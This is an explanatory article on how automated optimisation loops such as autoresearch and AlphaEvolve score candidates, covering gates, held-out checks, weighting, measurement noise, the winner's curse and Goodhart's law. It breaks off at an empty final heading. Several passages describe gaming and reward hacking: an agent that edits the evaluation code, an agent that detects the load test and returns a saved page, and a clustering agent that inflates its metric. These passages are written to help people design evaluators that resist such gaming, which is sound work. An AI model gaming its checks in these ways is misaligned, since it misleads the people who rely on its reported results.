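# Defining "better" for autonomous optimising agents outside machine learning: metrics, proxy failures and the bottleneck claim

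## How does an automated loop use a score to improve something?

An autonomous optimising agent is an AI system that improves something by trial and error without a person watching. It is usually a language model that can write and run code. The agent proposes a change, a computer scores the result, and the score determines whether the change stays. This cycle, called an optimisation loop, repeats and can run for days. Engineers have used such loops to shorten the training of AI models, speed up web software and free up capacity in data centres.

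Suppose a company gives an agent the code of its booking website on a Friday evening, tells it to "make this service better", and doesn't look at the work until Monday. The agent can write a plausible change in minutes, but then it has two versions of the site and no basis for choosing between them. "Better" could mean faster pages, fewer failed bookings, a lower server bill or more returning customers, and a change that improves one of these can worsen another. An engineer could judge each attempt, but the agent will make perhaps hundreds of them over the weekend with nobody watching. The company therefore needs a procedure that a computer can run on any version of the site and that returns a number.

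The goal is what the people running the loop want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The metric, or score, is the number the loop is meant to raise or lower. The evaluator is whatever produces that number for a candidate version, such as a program, a simulator or a real experiment. The company with the booking site has a goal and an agent, but no metric or evaluator.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a very small loop of this kind. It is designed to improve the training of a small language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. The agent may change anything in train.py, which contains the model and its training code, but it must not edit any other file, including prepare.py, which contains the evaluation code. The human writes program.md,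 a page of instructions in plain English.

A round begins with an idea, such as a deeper network or a different learning rate (the size of the steps by which the model corrects itself). The agent edits train.py and starts a training run, which stops after five minutes by the clock. The evaluator then works out how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of some text that it did not train on. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits, so lower is better. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; if not, it restores the old file. Written as a rule, with x for the current file, x′ for the edited one and s for the score:

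replace x with x′ if s(x′) < s(x); otherwise keep x.

About twelve rounds fit into an hour, and about a hundred into a night.

Most of the design is there to make the comparison between s(x′) and s(x) fair. The agent can't edit the evaluation code, since it could otherwise lower the score without improving the model. The fixed five minutes make runs comparable whatever the agent has changed. A bigger model learns more from each step but gets through fewer steps, and the score reflects both effects. Counting bits per byte, rather than per word or word fragment, keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's vocabulary. However, the time limit makes results depend on the machine, so comparing scores from different graphics processors (GPUs) is of little use.

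VentureBeat reported that one overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of just under 3%. When a user asked whether anyone would notice the difference, Karpathy replied that the gains in performance for a given amount of computing were real and substantial. He then left the agent running for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes worth keeping, or about 3% of its attempts. When Karpathy applied the 20 changes together to a larger model, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

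The test on the larger model matters because the small one had little use in itself. Its five-minute score was a proxy, a metric used in place of the goal because it takes less time or money to measure and usually moves with the goal. In this case, the improvements found using the proxy also worked on the larger model. Kahn quotes Karpathy's much broader conclusion that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or has a more efficient proxy. Others soon tried the method elsewhere. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, ran a variant on Liquid, the company's software for generating web pages, and Willison notes that it made parsing and rendering 53% faster.

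Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods for tuning AI models automatically. They had a point about the scoring, which works in much the same way, but the proposals are generated differently. AutoML systems mostly use random variation or evolutionary algorithms, often limited to options fixed in advance, while a language model can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write code outside any preset list.

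### Gates and held-out evaluations

One number seldom covers everything people care about, so a loop usually also has gates, which are pass-or-fail conditions, such as correct output, that a candidate must meet before its score counts. In *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, Smith (2026) built a file-compression loop with one number to improve and a few gates. He compares it to product work, where a team might try to improve a metric provided that a page never takes more than 500 milliseconds to load.

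Gates matter most when an agent can take an easy shortcut to a better score. An agent that has to make model training faster, for example, could train a worse model. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes a system at Amazon that speeds up training runs, in which a gate outside the agent blocks any change known to alter the training. Fixed code, rather than the agent, also determines which measurements are valid, which candidate leads and which one ships. On three of Amazon's production models, the resulting set-ups ran 1.7 times faster on average.

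Soon after the release, a user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, the text on which the evaluator computes the score. A gate does not prevent this. The model never trains on that text, but edits are kept or discarded based on the score, so after several hundred rounds some may have been kept because they happen to suit that text. To guard against this, people use a held-out evaluation, a measurement the agent never sees, to check whether gains on the visible score are real. In *AutoRSE* (2026), a test of how well agents can improve recommendation systems, the agent chooses between its experiments by their results on a public dataset, but its reward depends on a hidden one. Karpathy's larger model gives some of the same reassurance, since the agent had done its tuning on the small one.

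### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind had described a more elaborate loop, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Autoresearch keeps one current best version and builds on it, while AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and generates new ones from them. In the simplest setup, the user supplies a description of the problem, an initial program and an evaluation function (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The initial program can be crude, as long as it runs.

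In each round, the system draws a parent program from its database, plus several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes edits to the parent. The evaluator runs the edited program, which then goes into the database with its scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the user's evaluator measuring fitness and the better performers supplying the material for the next generation. The database also preserves variety, so a middling program with an unusual approach can still be chosen as a parent. This helps because a keep-or-revert loop gets stuck once every edit it can generate makes the current version worse, while a population offers other places to start from. When Novikov and colleagues switched evolution off and gave the language model the same initial program every time,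 results got clearly worse on both of the mathematical problems they tried.

The evaluator is a function, which Novikov and colleagues write as h, that takes a program and returns one or more numbers for the system to maximise. To search for the largest possible graph (a network of points and links) with some property, h runs the candidate program, checks that the graph it produces has the property, and returns the graph's size. The check is a gate and the size is a metric, and both can fit in a few lines of code. Even when users cared about only one metric, asking the system to maximise others as well often improved it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs which do well on different metrics are built differently, giving the language model a more varied set of programs to draw on.

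Evaluations can also take far longer than five minutes. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals where its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions, so it can use around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to evaluate a single candidate. The user can arrange tests from easiest to hardest and drop a candidate as soon as it does badly, to avoid wasting computing time on weak candidates.

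Google's use of AlphaEvolve in its own data centres shows how these parts work together. A machine that has run out of memory can take no more jobs, so any idle processors it has are stranded. AlphaEvolve searched for a better formula for assigning jobs to machines, using a simulator that replayed historical workloads as the evaluator. The search needed no elaborate gate, because the formula only ranks machines that the scheduling software has already found able to run the job. The engineers then tested the winning formula on recent workloads not used in the search, and introduced it across all of Google's machines. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is stronger evidence than a high score alone, because the formula also worked on unseen data and in real use.

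Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automated evaluator the main limitation of AlphaEvolve, and write that it "puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of our scope". *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the same point about this whole family of systems, which can work only in scientific fields that have evaluators.

### Why model training is a convenient case

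*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of autoresearch to a signal that is a single, unambiguous number, the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors and either went down or did not. That is true, but autoresearch also had other advantages. Researchers already agreed on the loss as a measure of progress, so Karpathy did not have to invent one. Text the model has not trained on is plentiful. A run takes minutes on a single GPU and harms nobody if it fails, and anyone who doubts a result can run both the old and new versions again under nearly identical conditions.

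A delivery company has little of this. It cares about fuel, late parcels and drivers' hours, but has no agreed rate for trading one against another. If it tries new routes on a Tuesday, the results also reflect that day's traffic and orders, and it cannot rerun the day with the old routes. When an experiment fails, customers get their parcels late. The company could use a simulator, as Google did, but the results would then depend on how well the simulator matches the roads.

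Advertising produces many numbers that a loop could use as a score. According to VentureBeat, Eric Siu, the founder of an advertising agency, has adapted Karpathy's loop to marketing. The agent changes part of an email, such as the subject line, sends it out, measures the rate of positive replies, and keeps or discards the change. Siu expects marketing teams to go from about 30 experiments a year to more than 36,500, or over 100 a day. Each experiment needs its own recipients and enough time for them to answer. The reply rate also doesn't measure how many sales the email caused, because some people who reply may not buy, and some who buy would have bought anyway.

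Even within machine learning, using a score becomes less convenient as the stakes rise. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of applying Karpathy's method to two systems behind Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments. In the slower system, a single round took 9 to 19 hours. The metric was how often a customer's next purchase was among the six books that the system rated most similar to an earlier purchase. A single agent stalled at 1.10 times the score of the hand-tuned version. After the team added a second agent to repair code before it ran and a third to suggest a new direction when progress stopped, the score reached 1.82 times the baseline on the same metric. The team did not run a controlled comparison, so some of that gain may be due to the extra rounds. The 1.82 came from the best of eleven evaluation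 dates, and the average was 1.63.

The other system sorted books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its problem was the metric itself. The main score measured how similar the books within a cluster were. The agent raised this score by allowing more and more clusters, until the lower levels of the hierarchy consisted of single books and were useless for browsing. The team added a restriction and further criteria. In 15 runs the agent never met all three usability criteria at once, and it never questioned whether they were the right ones. Chandran and colleagues had not yet checked either system's score against what customers did; trials with real users were still under way.

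*Weight Coding* (2026) shows one way to handle that last step. An agent directly edits the internal numbers of a large recommendation system and has tried more than 2,000 combinations of edits. It measures each type of edit on one day's data, measures the large effects again on other days, and throws out any that change from gain to loss. Engineers choose which of the remaining edits to test with real users, then use the results to decide what to ship.

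In all of these cases, people had to supply the score before the agent could start. VentureBeat ended its report on autoresearch with a version of the bottleneck claim, which has since become common. The claim is that autonomous optimising agents are limited by the difficulty of defining the score, not the difficulty of finding improvements.

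## How is a goal turned into a number that a computer can work out?

In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all Google Cloud customers. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), explains that customers write the evaluator themselves, run it on their own machines and send the scores back to AlphaEvolve. Google's developer guide therefore sets out a procedure to teach customers how to write a score.

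The main page on the subject, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, begins with three questions to answer before writing any code: what value the number represents, how the system computes it, and where the computation runs. The company with the booking website might answer that the number is the average time to load a search results page, that a load test computes it by replaying last week's searches, and that the test runs on a spare server. These answers define "better" as a shorter average load time, which already leaves out most of what it could have meant.

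### Four ways to produce a score

Google Cloud lists four methods, and says that almost every real project uses at least one of them.

- **Direct calculation** applies a formula to the candidate's output. If the candidate is a program that plans delivery routes, the evaluator runs it and adds up the kilometres.
- **A performance or load test** measures the running program, for example its speed or memory use. It needs the right hardware, a correctness check beforehand and repeated runs, because timings vary. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran each candidate on the graphics processors of their Frontier supercomputer and checked its numerical accuracy.
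- **A deterministic surrogate or simulation** stands in for something too slow, costly or noisy to measure directly. Google's data-centre simulator, which replayed past workloads, is one. "Deterministic" means that the same candidate always gets the same score, so the evaluator replays the same scenarios and fixes the seed from which the program generates its random choices.
- **Out-of-sample validation** suits candidates that produce a model, such as a sales forecaster. The evaluator fits the model to one set of data and scores it on another.

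Many projects combine two methods, with a cheap one to steer the search and an expensive one to confirm the winners.

The online retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts. The score combined the forecast error over the next 7 days with the error over the full 28 days, and added a strict penalty for underestimating sales, because Coolblue particularly wanted to avoid running out of stock. An ordinary error measure would count a surplus of ten washing machines and a shortage of ten as equally bad. After about 200 rounds, the forecast error had fallen by more than 5%.

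Whichever method the user picks, Google Cloud requires the score to rise whenever the solution gets better. In symbols, s(x′) > s(x) whenever x′ serves the goal better than x. If this held for every pair of candidates, a higher score could never mean a worse solution. But nobody can check every pair, because that would require a way to measure the goal itself, and anyone who had one would use it as the score. The booking company can instead take a few versions of its site that its engineers have already ranked, including a deliberately bad one, and check whether the score ranks them in the same order. A score that passes this check can still mislead once an agent starts optimising it.

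The score should also register small steps. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a program that plays matches in a tournament. If the score is the number of matches won, many candidates tie, and the search can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The suggested remedy is

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w below 1.

The second term can never add as much as one extra win, so it only breaks ties. With a larger w, the agent could do better by scoring many points in matches it loses.

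Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes or less, because a search needs so many of them. Its *Experimentation best practices* recommends trying from about 100 programs up to thousands, and suggests reworking the problem if the scores show no clear trend after roughly 1,550. At ten minutes each, one after another, 1,550 evaluations take almost eleven days. Klarna, a payments company that used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of a model, explored nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or about one every five minutes. The ten-minute limit applies to elapsed time, so the 100 hours of computing that Novikov and colleagues allow for a single candidate would meet it if split evenly across 600 machines.

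If none of the four methods gives a number without human help, Google Cloud considers the problem "not yet ready for AlphaEvolve", and the user must first build a surrogate or simulation that can. Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* also excludes problems with only a narrow set of options, problems with simple linear objectives, and the optimisation of images and videos, for which it recommends other tools.

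Building a simulation can be a large project in itself. The chemicals company BASF told Google that several attempts to model its supply network had failed before it used AlphaEvolve to produce a simulation from its own data. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that makes this kind of work part of the loop. A language model writes evaluators as programs that need few resources to run. The system uses a limited number of real evaluations, which need more resources, to calibrate these programs and decide which to keep. Real evaluations are still needed to tell whether the programs rank candidates correctly.

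Agents can also draft the rest of the specification. In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's Codex to write its own instructions for speeding up a program that finds neighbouring points. Codex produced a correctness contract, rules for accepting a change and a plan of experiments. But the researchers' short request had already named a metric, low latency (delay), and a gate, which was that the results must match those of a brute-force search. Codex turned these into detailed tests, but it did not have to work out what the researchers wanted.

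### Several aims at once

Most goals have several parts. The simplest way to combine them into one number is a weighted sum, which Google Cloud recommends to beginners. The evaluator multiplies each metric by a weight and adds the results.

The metrics first need a common scale. Suppose the booking site takes 200 milliseconds to answer a search and uses 600 megabytes of memory, and lower is better for both metrics. Candidate A takes 160 milliseconds and uses 900 megabytes, while candidate B takes 200 milliseconds and uses 500 megabytes. Adding the raw numbers gives 1,060 for A and 700 for B, so B wins. If the company records memory in gigabytes instead, the totals are 160.9 and 200.5, so A wins even though neither program has changed. To avoid this, Google Cloud advises dividing each metric by its baseline value before applying the weights.

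| | Latency | Memory | Score, weights 1 and 0.2 | Score, weights 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| A | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.833 | 1.17 | 1.42 |

With a memory weight of 0.2, A wins. With a weight of 0.5, B wins, and A is worse than the program the company started with, so a loop would throw it away. The two candidates tie at a weight of 0.3. (AlphaEvolve only maximises, so a user would put a minus sign in front of these scores.)

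The company can't find the right weight by running a load test. The measurements of A and B are the same in both columns, and the weights express how much the company cares about memory and latency. A weight of 0.5 means it would accept 10% more memory in return for 5% less latency. Prices can help, since the company knows what memory costs and might estimate how many bookings it loses to slow pages, but deciding that only money counts is a value judgement too. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied loops like AlphaEvolve to ten problems in computer systems. In one, which involved spreading work evenly across GPUs, they report struggling to weigh the evenness of the load against the speed of the algorithm.

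Data can help set the weights when several metrics are all proxies for one outcome. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system in which language models propose objectives, turn them into scoring functions and revise them after seeing what the search produces. One task was to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, that attach to a particular target. In laboratory tests, SAGA's combined score separated the designs that attached from those that did not, while no single metric did. The researchers could check the weights against these results, but the booking company has no experiment that could reveal the correct exchange rate between latency and memory.

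A company that does not want to fix the weights in advance can keep several candidates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. B dominates the baseline because it is equally fast and uses less memory. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the front. The front can also include candidates that no weighted sum would choose. For example, a third candidate with latency 0.9 and memory 1.3 would be on the front, but it beats A only if the memory weight is above 0.5 and beats B only if the weight is below about 0.21, so no weight makes it beat both.

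AlphaEvolve tracks the front when an evaluator returns several named metrics, but Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* recommends using only three to five. If each metric were an independent coin toss between two programs, the first program would win on every metric one time in 4 with two metrics, but one time in 1,024 with ten. With that many metrics, hardly any program dominates another, so nearly every program is on the front and the search has no direction. The front also only postpones the choice of weights, because the company must eventually pick one program to run.

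Another option is to turn one of the aims into a limit. A shop could maximise the share of products in stock while keeping its inventory within a budget. For the booking site, a memory limit of 1,000 megabytes makes A the winner, while a limit of 700 rules A out. B then gets no credit for the memory it saves, and it is no faster than the baseline, so a loop that keeps only improvements would discard it. Varying the limit traces out the front, but each new limit requires a new search.

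Evaluators usually require a candidate to be correct before they score its performance, rather than counting correctness as one term in the score. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the evaluator first checks that the code is valid and safe to run, then tests whether it behaves correctly, and only then measures its performance. A candidate that fails the first stage gets a huge penalty and never reaches the slower tests.

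The guide gives conflicting advice about the second stage. One page says that a wrong candidate should get a failing score however fast it is, while Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four of five tests scores 0.8. The argument for partial credit is that a nearly correct program may need only a small repair. For example, Cheng and colleagues saw a program that had exceeded a 600-second time limit become the best of its run after it was repaired.

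A score that combines speed and correctness can rank a wrong program above a correct one. Suppose the score is a program's speed-up minus the fraction of tests it fails. A correct program that runs twice as fast scores 2, while a program that runs three times as fast but fails one test in five scores 2.8. Multiplying the penalty by ten lowers the wrong program's score to 1. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns of this problem and recommends a much heavier penalty. A safe compromise is to use nearly correct programs as parents for new ones but accept only a fully correct program as the result.

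### Scores fitted to expert choices

Sometimes nobody can write a formula for the goal, but an expert can look at two results and pick the better one. Google Cloud suggests collecting many such choices and fitting a logistic regression to them, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The expert makes these choices before the search, and the fitted formula then scores every candidate. Google Cloud advises against having a language model grade candidates directly during the search, since this is slow, noisy and easy to exploit.

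The usual model for such choices, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each option a hidden utility u. The probability that the expert prefers option i to option j depends on the difference:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

Equal utilities give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, this is a form of logistic regression. To score programs that the expert has never seen, the utility must depend on things a computer can measure. For the booking site, it could be

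u = −(a × latency + b × memory).

The regression uses the differences in latency and memory between the two options in each pair to find the a and b that make the expert's choices most probable. The memory weight is then b/a. If the fit gives a = 10 and b = 5, the weight is 0.5, and the model predicts that the expert would choose B over A 79% of the time. A person still makes the value judgement, but choosing between two concrete programs is easier than naming a weight. Cheng and colleagues propose the same approach for their load-balancing problem.

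*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the assumptions behind the model. A single number must capture how good each option is, and the choice between two options must depend only on the difference between their numbers. Each choice must also be independent of the other choices and of who is judging. If two experts care about different things, fitting the model to their choices produces a compromise that may suit neither.

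Preferences must also be transitive, which means that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Even a careful expert's preferences can break this rule. Suppose three page designs rank as follows on speed, clarity and looks.

| Design | Speed | Clarity | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Y | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Z | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

An expert who always picks the design that is better on two of the three points will prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, since each design would need a higher score than itself. *Mind the Gap* (2026) says more generally that a single score can't fully represent cyclic preferences. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) reports that real comparison data frequently violate transitivity, as this expert's preferences do. The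 regression returns a score anyway, so it is worth checking the expert's answers for circles before using the score.

### What noise costs

A program's timings vary from run to run even if nobody changes it. An evaluator can deal with this by averaging repeated runs, and a standard formula gives the number it needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single run, which measures how widely runs scatter around their average, and let δ be the smallest improvement worth detecting. If the evaluator runs the old and new versions n times each, the difference between the two averages has a typical random error of

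SE = σ√(2/n).

To limit false alarms to 5%, the evaluator reports a difference only when it exceeds 1.96 SE. But if the true difference were exactly 1.96 SE, the measured one would fall short half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 SE larger. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE and solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)² for each version.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give this formula for clinical trials, where 5% and 80% are conventional choices.

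If runs vary by 2% and the company wants to detect a 1% gain, σ/δ is 2 and n is about 63 runs per version. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number for any effect half as large as the standard deviation. At five minutes each, the 126 runs take 10.5 hours. A loop like Karpathy's, which tries about a hundred edits in a night, could not test even one edit to this standard in a night. If it ran each version only once with this much noise, it would keep a true 1% improvement about 64% of the time and a true 1% deterioration about 36% of the time.

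Because the ratio is squared, detecting a gain of 0.5% takes about 251 runs of each version, while a gain of 4% takes about four. Many systems also vary by more than 2%. *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?* (2025) measured 3.69% variation in the throughput of a cloud application. In *SWE-Perf* (2025), a test of how well language models speed up real software, the average variation was almost 11%. With that much variation, detecting a 1% gain would take about 1,900 runs of each version. SWE-Perf avoids this problem by looking for large effects, using a 30% improvement as the threshold for selecting tasks.

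The formula also assumes that results vary around a single level of performance. *TUNA* (2025) found that some cloud machines have two, because they slow down sharply after using up an allowance of extra processing power. If the old version runs mostly on slow machines, the new one looks better than it is. Running both versions back to back on the same machine guards against this, and it can reduce the number of runs needed when the same disturbances affect both. Running every candidate a few times and repeating only the promising ones also saves time. Even then, if an agent tests 100 useless edits at the 5% level, two or three will look like improvements by chance.

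More runs do not help if the test is too easy. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, re-examined 1,538 programming tasks, each with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. They ran both solutions 30 times and found that only 6.11% of the "faster" programs were significantly faster. Of 308 failures they examined by hand, 99 contained no meaningful improvement. The other 209 contained changes that could plausibly speed up the program, but the test inputs were too small to show a difference, just as two ways of sorting a list take about the same time if the list has four items.

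*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these precautions to test agents that optimise code. The evaluator checks each program on hidden inputs and gives no partial credit for correctness. It then times the program on inputs of different sizes and counts a speed-up only if it is statistically significant. Otherwise it records a speed-up of 1, meaning no change.

### A checklist for scores

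| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The score rises when the goal is better served | Compare its rankings with those of experts or a more direct measurement |
| Automatic | A computer produces the score without human help | Leave the evaluator running overnight on old candidates |
| Fast | An evaluation takes minutes | Multiply its duration by the number of candidates and repeats |
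| Repeatable | The same candidate gets the same score | Score the unchanged baseline 20 or 30 times |
| Sensitive | The score registers the smallest improvement that matters | Use the sample-size formula, then try a change known to help |
| Hard to game | The agent can't raise the score without serving the goal | Try to cheat it, and compare the winners' scores with a held-out evaluation |

Improving one of these properties often makes another worse. A simulator that models every packet in a network is more realistic than one that models whole connections, but it takes longer to run. Fixing the workload makes a score repeatable, but the agent may then find a program that suits only that workload. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a scheduling problem for cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at short notice. When the evaluator used a single pattern of availability, the resulting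 programs did worse on other patterns. Using varied patterns reduced the problem, but each additional pattern takes time to run.

Information that helps the agent can also make a score easier to game. In the same scheduling problem, the agent cut costs by 7.7% when it saw only the overall result and by 13.0% when it also saw the five worst cases. When it saw a breakdown of every case, the saving fell to 10.2%, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting (the programs became too closely tailored to the test cases).

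Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, measured the conflict between validity and sensitivity. They wanted to improve the main metric of a large recommendation system in the long term, so they compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments. The short-term value of the main metric was the best guide to its long-term value, but it was also the least likely of the 70 to show a significant change. In general, the more sensitive a metric was, the less closely it followed the long-term result. By combining metrics with different weights, the team found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the main metric and consistently moved in the same direction. Choosing those weights required many past experiments with known long-term results.

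## Why can a score rise while the thing it measures does not improve?

A proxy that tracked the goal in past experiments may stop tracking it once an agent starts to optimise the proxy. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a paper on UK monetary policy, which he presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it for control purposes. The Reserve Bank of Australia credits the paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The usual wording today, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses audits of British universities.

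Strathern's sentence, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not always true. Karpathy's agent was set to improve a score from five-minute training runs, and the changes it found also sped up the training of a larger model. The sentence also covers several problems that need different remedies.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a metric and a goal.

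The simplest reason is called regressional Goodhart. A measured score is the true value plus some error, so picking the highest score also picks favourable errors. If a loop times a hundred edits to the booking website and keeps the fastest, the winner is probably a fairly good edit that also happened to run while the server was quiet.

In an extremal failure, optimisation moves candidates into a range where the usual relationship between the score and the thing it measures no longer holds. Amazon's book-clustering agent did this when it raised the similarity of the books in each cluster until many clusters held a single book. Greater similarity probably makes browsing easier among the clusterings people would normally build. Sometimes the metric was only an approximation that worked in the ordinary range. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low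 in winds stronger than it was built for.

Causal failures come from acting on a correlation. Suppose the booking company's records show that visitors who open more pages of search results make more bookings. They do both because they are keen to travel. An agent that splits the results over more pages will raise the number of pages opened without making anyone keener to travel.

The adversarial mechanism involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person who chose the metric, such as a hotel owner who learns how the site ranks hotels. The optimising agent can also be the adversary. If its only task is to lower the load time in a test, it could write code that detects the test and returns a saved page.

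Researchers disagree about what counts as reward hacking. Some use the term for any proxy gap, which is the difference between improvement on the visible score and improvement on a measure closer to the goal. Others reserve it for deliberate exploits like the saved page. A proxy gap can be large even without an exploit.

### The best of a hundred changes

Suppose an agent tests 100 edits that have no effect on speed, and each measured gain contains a random, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The largest of the 100 errors is, on average, about 2.5%, so the highest-scoring edit appears to gain about that much. With 1,000 such edits, the highest-scoring one appears to gain about 3.2%.

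Real edits do have effects, so now suppose that the true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The variances add, and the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12%. The winner appears to gain 2.5 times that, about 2.8%. To estimate what it is really worth, multiply by the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

true gain ≈ measured gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) = 2.8% × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.56%.

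Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a general form of this equation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Four-fifths of the apparent gain is luck, and the winner has about a one-in-nine chance of being slower than the original program.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is worst when there are many close competitors. If one candidate is far ahead of the rest, its lead is unlikely to be luck, and its score needs little correction.

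Repeating each measurement and averaging the results reduces the noise. For the same 100 edits:

| Runs per edit | Noise | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.80% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.77% | 0.89% |
| 16 | 0.25% | 1.40% | 1.12% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.25% | 1.25% |

Better measurement lowers the reported gain but increases the real one, so a manager who compared two loops by their reported gains would choose the worse one. Repeating tests can also be a better use of computing time than testing more edits. With 1,000 runs, a company could test 1,000 edits once each and get a winner worth about 0.72%, or test 100 edits ten times each and get one worth about 1.06%.

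### Why the errors accumulate

A keep-if-better loop makes this kind of selection in every round. The resulting problem depends on how the loop handles the current version's score.

Some loops store the score that the current version got when it won and require later versions to beat it, so a lucky score remains the one to beat. After 100 useless edits, the stored score is about 2.5% above the true performance, and the loop reports progress that did not happen. An edit that brings a real 1% improvement then has only about a 7% chance of beating the stored score, so the loop rejects most real improvements.

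A loop can avoid this by measuring both versions again in every round, but it will still accept some bad edits. Suppose every edit makes the program 0.5% slower and each comparison has an error of 1%. About 31 of 100 edits will look like improvements, with an average apparent gain of 0.64%. Someone who adds up these gains will report that the program is about 20% faster, when it is about 15% slower.

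Most edits in a real loop may well be harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes experiments in which language models repeatedly rewrote a text that began as a single sentence. The first rewrite was often an improvement, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the version they were meant to replace. Stronger models did little better. *SAGE* (2026) describes a deployed system that improves a language model's instructions in cycles. Chaining the measured gains of successive winners gives a total of 29.4%, which the developers call optimistically biased because the noise in each measurement was larger than the typical real difference between candidates.

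The remedy is to measure the winner again and ignore the score that got it chosen. The error in the new measurement did not affect the choice, so it is as likely to be unfavourable as favourable. In the example above, repeated new measurements would average 0.56%. One more run isn't enough, since it has the same 1% noise. Detecting a gain of 0.56% by the standard in the previous section (5% false alarms, 80% detection) takes about 25 repeats, far fewer runs than repeating all 100 edits 25 times. But if the company re-measures ten finalists and picks the best of them, the new winner needs another fresh measurement because it was also selected by its score.

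Repeated measurements must also vary whatever caused the error. Running a program again works for timing noise, but if the evaluator always uses the same test questions or random seed, it needs new ones. In the rewriting experiments, when the loop chose a winner using 16 test items, the winner's advantage on other items was only 1% to 51% of its advantage on those 16.

Where fresh data are scarce, the company can correct the estimate with the formula instead. The measured gains in the example have a variance of 1.25. Repeated runs of the unchanged program would show that noise accounts for 1, leaving 0.25 for real differences. In the rewriting experiments, this kind of correction reduced the error in the winners' average estimated advantage from 5 percentage points to within 0.6 points of the held-out result. If all candidates are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change which one ranks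 first, but it helps the company decide whether the winner is worth adopting. *Valuing Winners* (2026) recommends choosing a correction to suit the decision, since a method that helps to pick the best candidate may not be the best for estimating its value.

### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

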